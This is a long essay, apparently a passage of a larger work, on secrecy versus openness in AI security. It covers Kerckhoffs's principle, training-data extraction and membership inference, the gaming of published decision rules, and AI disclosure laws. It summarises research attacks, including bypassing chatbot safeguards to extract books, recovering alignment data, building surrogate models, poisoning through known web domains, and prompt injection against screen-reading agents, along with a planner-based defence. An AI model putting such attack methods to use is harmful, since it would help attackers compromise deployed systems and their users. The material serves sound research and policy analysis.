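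Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, code books and machines used to write in cipher. The French army then relied on a code dictionary. Kerckhoffs thought the dictionary was a bad secret because the enemy might capture a copy in any battle if many officers carried one. The army therefore had to restrict ciphers to its most senior commanders. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. He also thought that officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer of the mistakes that give keys away.

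Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries replied that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs objected that some messages stay important for longer, such as a report from a besieged city to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every other message that uses the same key. Changing the key would help, but he warned against counting on this during a long campaign.

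The same objections apply to AI. Secrecy might delay an attacker for months, but once they find a weakness, they can exploit it against everyone who uses the same model until the developer repairs it.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to build a system as if the enemy already knew how it worked, though they can still keep the details private as an extra precaution. Critics use the phrase "security through obscurity" for the opposite approach, in which the system is safe only while nobody knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that developers can't reasonably expect to keep the workings of a defence secret, even from attackers who can only send queries.

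### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence can depend on a small amount of secret information. They say that, in general, the secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system should be unable to extract any information about it.

If a classifier adds the same secret numbers to its scores every time, an attacker who expects a score of 0.6 and sees 0.9 can subtract to find that the secret number is 0.3. Random numbers that the classifier draws afresh for each input are a much better secret, because learning an old one doesn't help to predict the next.

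The table extends these tests to five things a developer might want to hide.

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Hard to extract with queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Yes | Yes, if the seed is secret |
| Decision threshold | Yes, within limits | No |
| System prompt | The wording is, but its content may not be | No |
| Model weights | No | Mostly, but attackers can copy the behaviour |
| Training data | No | Only partly |

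A decision threshold is the score at which a system's decision changes. Suppose the toy spam filter gives every message a score from 0 to 100 and its provider keeps the threshold secret. A spammer who can work out the scores could send a message that scores 50, see whether it arrives, and keep testing the middle of the remaining range. Seven messages would find the threshold to within one point. The provider can change the threshold in seconds, but the spammer can find the new one just as quickly. The provider also can't move the threshold far without blocking more ordinary mail or letting in more spam.

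A system prompt is a set of instructions, such as which products to recommend, that an operator gives a chatbot before each conversation. Users can infer some of these instructions from the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot may also repeat them. The operator can quickly rewrite the prompt, but a new version that does the same job will reveal much the same information. Operators should therefore assume that users will learn the prompt's contents, and keep passwords out of it.

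Someone who can only send queries can distil a model into a rough copy, but will find it much harder to recover its weights. Theft or a leak is the greater danger, because the developer would have to train a new model to replace the exposed weights. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that researchers often can't afford to train even one large language model from scratch. The new model may also share the old one's weaknesses, just as retrained versions of the Go program KataGo still misjudged rings of stones.

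Training data are even harder to replace than weights, because the developer needs new data as well as a new training run. The new data have to teach the model the same skills, so they will probably resemble the old data. An attacker may therefore still find a surrogate model trained on the old data useful.

Much of the training data was never secret. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) lists the sources for OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish all its training data. The sources include web pages, computer code, academic papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange questions. Someone trying to guess what a more secretive company used could start with the same list.

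### Recovering training data from a model

Attackers can also learn about the training data from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, meaning their weights contain enough information to recover it. Getting a model to reproduce this text is called extraction.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards.

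Most books were much harder to extract. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mainly ones that an open model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. An attacker also learns little from extracting a famous novel, since they could have guessed it was in the training data.

Extraction is more useful when it recovers data that the developer made or bought specially. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered large amounts of such data from open models, namely the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Training a raw model on the recovered data restored a meaningful part of the original assistant's performance. Counting only close word-for-word matches would have missed at least nine-tenths of the recovered data.

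An attacker who has a model's weights may not need the original data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched public web pages for text that would change the weights in a similar way. In one test, a model trained on the pages they selected classified news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen pages and a benchmark of 88%. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used weights to estimate how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each type of source. Their best estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for one small model and 10 for another.

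Membership inference means finding out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text better if they were trained on it, so a simple test measures how well the model predicts the document. But some documents are easy to predict even for models that weren't trained on them, so a stronger test compares the model with reference models, some trained on the document and some not.

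Researchers usually score these tests by their AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well the stronger kind of test could do. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 on models of up to a billion parameters that were trained in one pass over a typical amount of data. Repetition made documents easier to detect. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the training data and went through it twice.

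Other tests have done no better on larger models. Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests, some old and some new, on versions of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68.

Some earlier tests seemed better because of how researchers chose the documents. One popular benchmark compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a test can do well by recognising recent text, without detecting whether the model was trained on it. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. When they used unmatched groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

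*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) argues that even a good AUC can be misleading. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate documents was in the training data, and a test flags 70% of the documents that were and 10% of those that weren't. Out of 100,000 candidates, it will correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 9,990, so more than 99% of its flags will be wrong.

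Developers can therefore still do fairly well at hiding which documents they used, at least from these tests. But this may not protect them much, because an attacker who wants to build a surrogate can often use similar documents instead. The tests may also improve. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that trains a model further to make it reconstruct its training data. The method beat earlier tests at every stage of training, which suggests that weights contain more information about the data than those tests found.

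### What an imperfect secret can still do

A secret that fails both of Carlini and colleagues' tests can still be useful if it delays attackers long enough for defenders to respond.

The extraction experiments provide some indirect evidence that barriers make attacks harder. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter, after producing 4.0% of the book. But these barriers were refusals and filters rather than hidden information, so the experiments don't show how much secrecy itself adds.

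Secrecy can also make attackers easier to detect. An attacker without a copy of the model may have to send thousands of queries to the company's servers, and the company can notice the pattern and close the account. This works only if the company monitors queries, and it won't stop an attacker who can build a good enough surrogate model.

The case for secrecy is strongest when outsiders can't query the system. Carlini and colleagues' second test assumes that they can, which is true of a public chatbot but may not be of a military image classifier. An enemy who never sees the classifier's outputs can't search for its threshold or distil it. The training data might then be the enemy's best source of information, so Sadler's worry about military datasets is more reasonable than it would be for a commercial chatbot.

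Such a system can still leak, because an enemy might capture the equipment or watch it operate in the field. Kerckhoffs's objection to code dictionaries also applies to a dataset, because everyone who collects, labels or stores the data has access to it. If one of them leaks the dataset, the army can't replace it as quickly as it could replace a key.

A defender can instead keep only a small part of the system secret, such as a key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, designed a classifier that rearranges each picture's pixels according to a secret key before classifying it. They assumed that attackers knew the training data and the design but not the key. They reported that the classifier worked well against two standard attacks, but they tested it only on small pictures of digits and clothing.

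Taran and colleagues suggested giving every self-driving car its own key, so that an attacker who learned one key could not use it against the other cars. However, each classifier has to learn from pictures rearranged with its own key, so replacing a key means retraining the classifier, whereas changing a cipher's key takes seconds.

### Open review and the HAWK signature scheme

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a weakness rather than exploit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would take 12 months to find a weakness in a secret system and its developer would take 18, leaving the attackers six months to exploit it. If the developer published the details, attackers might find the weakness in six months, but outside researchers might find it in four. Secrecy would have delayed the attackers but still left users worse off. The result would be different if few outsiders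 looked for weaknesses, or if the developer couldn't fix the ones they reported.

Cryptographers use open review to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a new system. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes proposed schemes so that anyone can try to break them. HAWK was a proposal for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers intended it to resist attacks by quantum computers. They submitted it in June 2023, and in May 2026 it became one of nine schemes to reach the third round of review.

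Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced an attack on HAWK found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and *HAWK-$n$ Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension $n/2 + 1$* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use it to reduce the problem to one with far fewer dimensions.

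For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break but much weaker than intended. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. They explain on the HAWK website that simple repairs, such as doubling the size of the keys, would make it uncompetitive with other schemes.

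Nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it put no users at risk. If its designers had kept it secret and sold it, the weakness might have gone unnoticed until an attacker obtained the details. But experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, so publishing a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults in time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

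AI makes this kind of search easier for both attackers and reviewers. That strengthens the case for reviewing systems before deployment, when a weakness does little harm. It also makes it riskier to publish the details of a system that people already use and that nobody can quickly repair.

Open review may work less well for neural networks than for ciphers. When NIST lost HAWK, it still had eight other candidates. Researchers found KataGo's weakness because they could study the program freely, but after several attempts to repair it, the program was still vulnerable to variants of the same attack. Cryptographers can also put everything that has to stay secret into a key and replace the key if it leaks, while a neural network has no separate part that its developer can replace.

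### Defences for an attacker who can predict the plan

Developers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing a system, by testing it against an attacker who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker must be free to adapt to the defence, because older attacks may fail for reasons a new attack could get around. In 2025, Nasr and others found that many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

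Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent might read a web page that contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and follow them instead of the user's. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the user's task and which tools the agent has, and can roughly predict the agent's plan.

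One defence uses two models. The first, a planner, writes a complete plan before the agent looks at the screen, including what to do if, for example, a cookie banner appears. The second looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, such as whether there is a banner and where to click. The planner never sees the web page, so nothing on the page can add a new step to the plan.

This works only because computer tasks are fairly predictable. The planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen, and its plans contained about 40 branches on average. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that the agent didn't use in a given run. An attacker may be able to guess many of these branches too, but that doesn't let them add a step to the plan.

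With this protection, agents built on the most capable models kept at most 57% of their original performance on a standard set of computer tasks, although some smaller models improved. The attacker can still deceive the model that looks at the screen, and so lead the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tested extra checks, such as having an independent model confirm what is on the screen, but these can't guarantee that the agent will choose the right branch.

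## What transparency gives adversaries and everyone else

A developer who has built a system to withstand a well-informed attacker can safely publish more about it. Many people besides attackers want the information. A loan applicant may want to know what score the bank requires, a novelist whether a chatbot was trained on her books, and a researcher whether a model's training data included the questions on a test. Attackers can read whatever these people read, so the risk of publishing something depends on how much it adds to what attackers can learn by probing the system.

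### Publishing a decision rule

Applicants who know a bank's lending rule may find a way to satisfy it without becoming better borrowers. Strategic classification, the field in which Geary and Gouk studied randomised rules, is about choosing rules when people will respond this way. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game in which the decision-maker commits to a rule and each person then makes a best response, changing their features if acceptance is worth the money or effort. The decision-maker wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything.

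Their opening example is school admissions. Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose among applicants. But parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

A loan rule, with invented numbers, shows how a decision-maker can correct for this. Suppose that people with a credit score of 600 or more repay their loans and everyone else defaults, so the bank sets its cutoff at 600. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each added point costs $20 but makes nobody more likely to repay. An applicant who raises their score from x to y gains

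1,000 × a(y) − 20 × (y − x),

where a(y) is 1 if the bank approves a score of y and 0 if it doesn't. No applicant will pay for more than 1,000/20 = 50 points. If the bank publishes its cutoff, anyone above 550 can profitably reach it, and the bank will lend to people between 550 and 600 who won't repay.

The bank can raise the cutoff to 650. Then only people who started above 600 will find it worth paying for the points they lack, so the bank lends to the same people it would have if nobody had gamed the rule. But someone with a true score of 610 now has to spend $800 to get a loan they already deserved. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research by Milli and others on this "social burden".

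The correction also depends on everyone facing the same costs. An applicant who can buy points for $10 each can climb from 550 to 650. One who pays $40 a point can climb only 25 points, so the bank will refuse them even if their true score is 620.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a simple structure, as they do here. They tested it on spam from a Brazilian social network, where removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of a spammer's message. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

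For arbitrary costs, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a locally optimal rule is also hard to find, under a similar assumption. A bank that has to publish its rule may therefore have to settle for one that is worse than the best possible rule.

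### When hiding the rule backfires

If applicants could learn nothing about the rule, the bank would do best to keep its cutoff at 600 and hide it. It would lend to the right people, and nobody would waste money on points. Hardt and colleagues doubt that the rule can stay secret, because it may leak or outsiders may work it out from the bank's decisions. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system, which campaigners tried to reverse-engineer by asking the public to donate their data.

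Ghalme and colleagues studied a bank that raises its cutoff to allow for gaming but also keeps the new cutoff secret. They define the price of opacity as

error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the same rule published.

In the loan example, suppose the hidden cutoff is 650, but applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 630. People with scores between 600 and 630 pay to reach 630, those between 630 and 650 do nothing because they think they already qualify, and the bank refuses both groups. A 20-point error has led the bank to turn away good borrowers across a 50-point range. If applicants had guessed 670 instead, those between 600 and 620 would have given up, and many others would have paid for points they didn't need.

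The price of opacity can be negative, because applicants' wrong guesses about a hidden rule sometimes cancel out the bank's own mistakes. But this can happen only for applicants the published rule would get wrong. Suppose that rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and hiding it changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can be corrections, so at least 7% must be new mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is always positive when the share of applicants whose outcome changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

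They also simulated applicants to Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, using 20,222 real loan records. Each applicant saw a sample of past decisions, inferred the rule and changed their features to fit it. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when samples were small, and still raised it by about 4 when applicants saw 4,096 past decisions, far more than a real applicant is likely to see. When samples were small, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the published rule would have accepted.

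Applicants with few useful contacts did worst. Ghalme and colleagues describe one user in Prosper's social network who would have qualified without changing anything. Nearly all of that user's contacts had been refused, so the user guessed the rule badly, made changes and was refused too.

These results are not a general argument against secrecy. The study used the website's own risk scores to decide who was creditworthy, and no real applicant responded to the rule. It also compared hiding and publishing a rule designed for applicants who know it, and a bank that could keep its cutoff secret wouldn't need such a rule.

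### Gaming and real improvement

Publishing a rule is much more attractive if applicants can satisfy it by becoming better borrowers. Suppose an applicant with a score of 580 spends $400 paying off debts, reaches 600 and is now as likely to repay as anyone else with that score. The bank has gained a good customer, whom it would have turned away if it had raised the cutoff to 650. Ghalme and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on rules that reward this kind of effort.

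Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, give three questions for judging whether disclosure will lead to harmful gaming:

- How closely does the measured feature follow what the decision-maker really cares about?
- How easily can people change it?
- Do the changes lead to wrong decisions?

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* argues that people can game decision rules in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. For example, a bank risks little by publishing the weight it gives to the length of an applicant's credit history, since nobody can quickly acquire a longer one. Publishing the weight it gives to missed payments is also fairly safe, because the obvious way to improve that record is to pay on time. The number of credit cards is riskier to disclose if people can open new accounts without becoming more reliable.

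The argument is weaker when applied to attackers than to applicants. A spammer can change the words in a message with almost no effort, and the message is still spam. The toy spam filter is therefore a poor candidate for transparency on all three questions, and publishing its weights would help spammers. Cofone and Strandburg object to blanket claims about gaming, but their questions allow for secrecy in cases like this.

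Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The algorithm game*, describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, with examples from credit scoring, hiring, criminal investigation and corporate reputation management. They accept that gaming can give people more control over how others judge them. But gaming often makes decisions less accurate, wastes effort on both sides, and favours people who are more willing or able to do it. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), an earlier version of Cofone and Strandburg's article, calls their paper one of the few serious analyses of gaming but finds that it says too little about when disclosure matters.

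Van den Boom defends gaming more strongly in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that it can be a legitimate way to contest a decision in insurance, health and welfare.

Raising the cutoff is one countermove. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) draws attention to another, the risk of an audit. In the loan example, suppose the bank keeps its cutoff at 600, announces that it will check a random share q of successful applicants, and can always recognise points that someone has bought. It cancels the loans of those it catches and fines them $2,000. An applicant with a true score of 599 needs only one point, so they have the most to gain from gaming, which is worth

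(1 − q) × 1,000 − q × 2,000 − 20 = 980 − 3,000q.

This is negative if the bank checks more than about a third of successful applicants. Honest applicants then pay nothing, unlike with a cutoff of 650, but the bank must pay for the checks. If the checks are sometimes wrong, it will also fine some honest applicants.

### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

An organisation with good reason to keep its rule secret can still prove that it follows the rule. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and others, proposes a way to do this. The Living Library summarises the article's aim as procedural regularity, which means deciding every case consistently under rules announced in advance.

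*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes the method as a combination of two cryptographic tools. The first is a cryptographic commitment. Before deciding any cases, the bank computes a short code from its rule and a secret random number, and publishes the code. Outsiders can't work out the rule from the code, and the bank can't later find a different rule that fits it. Without the random number, if the rule were a single cutoff between 300 and 850, an outsider could find it by computing the code for each of the 551 possibilities.

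The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For each applicant, the bank proves that the rule behind the published code leads to the decision it made. Anyone can then check that the bank used the same rule for every applicant. Another talk abstract, Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, explains that this works even if the whole rule stays secret.

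*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret surveillance by law enforcement and finds them efficient enough for the whole US federal court system. Proofs about a large neural network would be harder to produce than proofs about a cutoff, because the network does far more arithmetic per decision.

An attacker learns almost nothing from the code and the proofs. They can still probe the rule by watching which applicants succeed, but they could do that anyway. A bank can, however, apply an unfair rule consistently. To show that it isn't doing so, the bank would also have to prove something about the rule's content, such as that the rule ignores race, or let an auditor read it.

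### What disclosure laws require

A published cutoff is a single number, while a language model's training data may include billions of web pages. So far, lawmakers have asked developers to describe the data rather than release it.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. Most providers have to list the top 10% of domains, but small companies can list fewer. Providers can describe privately licensed data in general terms.

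The Act requires providers, including open-source developers, to publish a summary even when they have trade secrets to protect. To accommodate those secrets, the summary should be broad in coverage rather than technically detailed. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. As adopted, it let the Commission begin fining providers in August 2026 and gave providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

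California's AB 2013 asks for less detail about individual sources. FindLaw (2025) gives the text, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. These include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned the data, and why
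- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues.

The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and national security or military systems available only to a federal entity. It has no general exemption for trade secrets, and according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it doesn't exempt small companies or open models either. The law sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

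California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers safety practices and doesn't require a training data summary. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers can remove details from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

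The EU's list of domains would probably help an attacker most, because it shows where a developer has collected text and may collect it again. But a domain that supplied a lot of text is less likely to have expired than the cheap ones Carlini and colleagues bought. Large sites where anyone can post would be more useful to a poisoner, and many of those are easy to guess without the list. California's requirement to describe data cleaning could also help someone write text that passes a developer's filters, though a high-level description won't reveal the exact thresholds.

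### The challenge to California's law

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argues that the law violates its right to free speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company also objects to the exemptions, because they let developers of security and military models keep secrets that developers of creative-writing models must disclose.

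Security is a good reason to exempt models that only a federal agency can use, because secrecy protects a system best when outsiders can't query it.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had described trade secrets in general terms without showing that its own datasets were unusual. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech grounds, but could suspend the law only if xAI was likely to win.

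xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but the court's reasoning could reach further. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other transparency laws, both current and future.

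xAI also told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is a commercial objection, and a rival has more use for the information than most attackers do, since similar data are often enough to build a surrogate.

The summaries posted so far contain little that an attacker couldn't have guessed. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names only broad categories. An illustrator couldn't use either one to find out whether a particular drawing was in the training data, because the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

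### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall reflects changes in the index as well as in companies' behaviour. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its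 model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the finished models. Security might explain some of the secrecy about data, but it is a poor explanation for withholding how much water training used or how many users each country has, because those figures wouldn't help anyone predict the model's output. Wan and colleagues think the scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

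Companies that release their models' weights don't necessarily disclose much else. Of these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Anyone can download the last three companies' models and run white-box attacks on them, but outsiders know little about how the companies made them.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they used to measure performance. A model that trained on the test questions may score well because it memorized the answers rather than because it can work them out. Publishing the percentage of overlap for each test would greatly help customers and researchers while giving attackers almost no help.

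### What outsiders do with open data

Outsiders have found serious problems in public training data. Carlini and colleagues could report the expired domains in image collections because the maintainers had published the addresses. Waight and colleagues could search a public dataset for text from Chinese state media, but had only indirect evidence for commercial models.

Researchers who support California's law expect disclosure to reveal other problems too. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can hide personal information, overlap with tests, and copyrighted or illegal material. The Open Markets Institute, which also supports the law, adds bias and market concentration. A high-level summary might show only that such problems are possible, and somebody has to search the data itself to find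 a private medical record or a copied book.

A company's own account may also be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta identified nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material for its AI. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me," according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Outsiders would struggle to check by testing the model, because even the best tests for whether a document was in the training data often fail.

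A fully open model avoids this problem. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, training code and training data of its OLMo models, so other researchers can check its results, change one part of the training process and measure the effect. Shi and colleagues, for example, could score their membership tests properly only because they knew which documents OLMo 2 was trained on.

An attacker who has OLMo's weights doesn't need to train a surrogate model, so the training data are little help in finding inputs that fool OLMo. The data are more useful for poisoning the next version, if its developers collect from the same sources.

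Open review can miss faults, as it did with HAWK. A dataset of several trillion words is too large for people to read, so outsiders need search tools, computing power and a reason to use them.

### Who sees the information, and when

Developers can choose how much detail to release, to whom and when.

| Disclosure | What people outside the company can check | What an attacker gains beyond probing |
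|---|---|---|
| Public summary | General types of data and dates | Little, because the main sources are easy to guess |
| List of web addresses | Whether a developer used a particular page | Pages to buy or edit before a later download |
| Full dataset | Copied works, bias and overlap with tests | The exact examples, for a closer surrogate |
| Confidential access for auditors | Only what the auditors report | Nothing, unless the information leaks |
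| Full release after a delay | Everything, but possibly too late to act | Less help with poisoning, but still data for a surrogate |

An exact list of training documents adds more than any other disclosure to what an attacker can learn by probing, because outsiders are bad at telling which documents a model trained on. But information that is hard to get isn't always useful to an attacker. Someone who wants to evade an image classifier may do nearly as well with similar pictures as with the actual training images, while someone who wants to poison future copies of a dataset can use a list of web addresses immediately. A developer who publishes such a list should therefore also publish hashes of the documents.

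Auditors with confidential access could search the full data for copyrighted books, personal information or test questions. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people with access, as it did with the French army's code books. If each of 20 auditors independently had a 1% chance of leaking the data in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A developer can reduce this risk by having auditors run their searches on its own computers and take away only the results.

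The developer could also show an auditor an incomplete dataset. A cryptographic commitment would help here too. If the developer publishes a code for its dataset before training begins, an auditor can later confirm that the dataset hasn't changed since. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

The public would still have to trust the auditors. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information to private audiences, and argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency does. But publishing some information would defeat its purpose. A bank's auditor can check tomorrow's list of applicants selected for random inspection, but the bank can't let the applicants see it.

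Delaying publication works best for information that quickly loses its value to attackers. Nobody can plant an edit in a completed Wikipedia snapshot, so its maintainers could safely publish exactly when they copied each article, provided the next snapshot follows a different order. Training data loses its value more slowly, because developers often reuse much of it in later models. If a company releases a dataset two years after training and its current model still depends on the same data, an attacker can use the dataset to build a surrogate for the current model.
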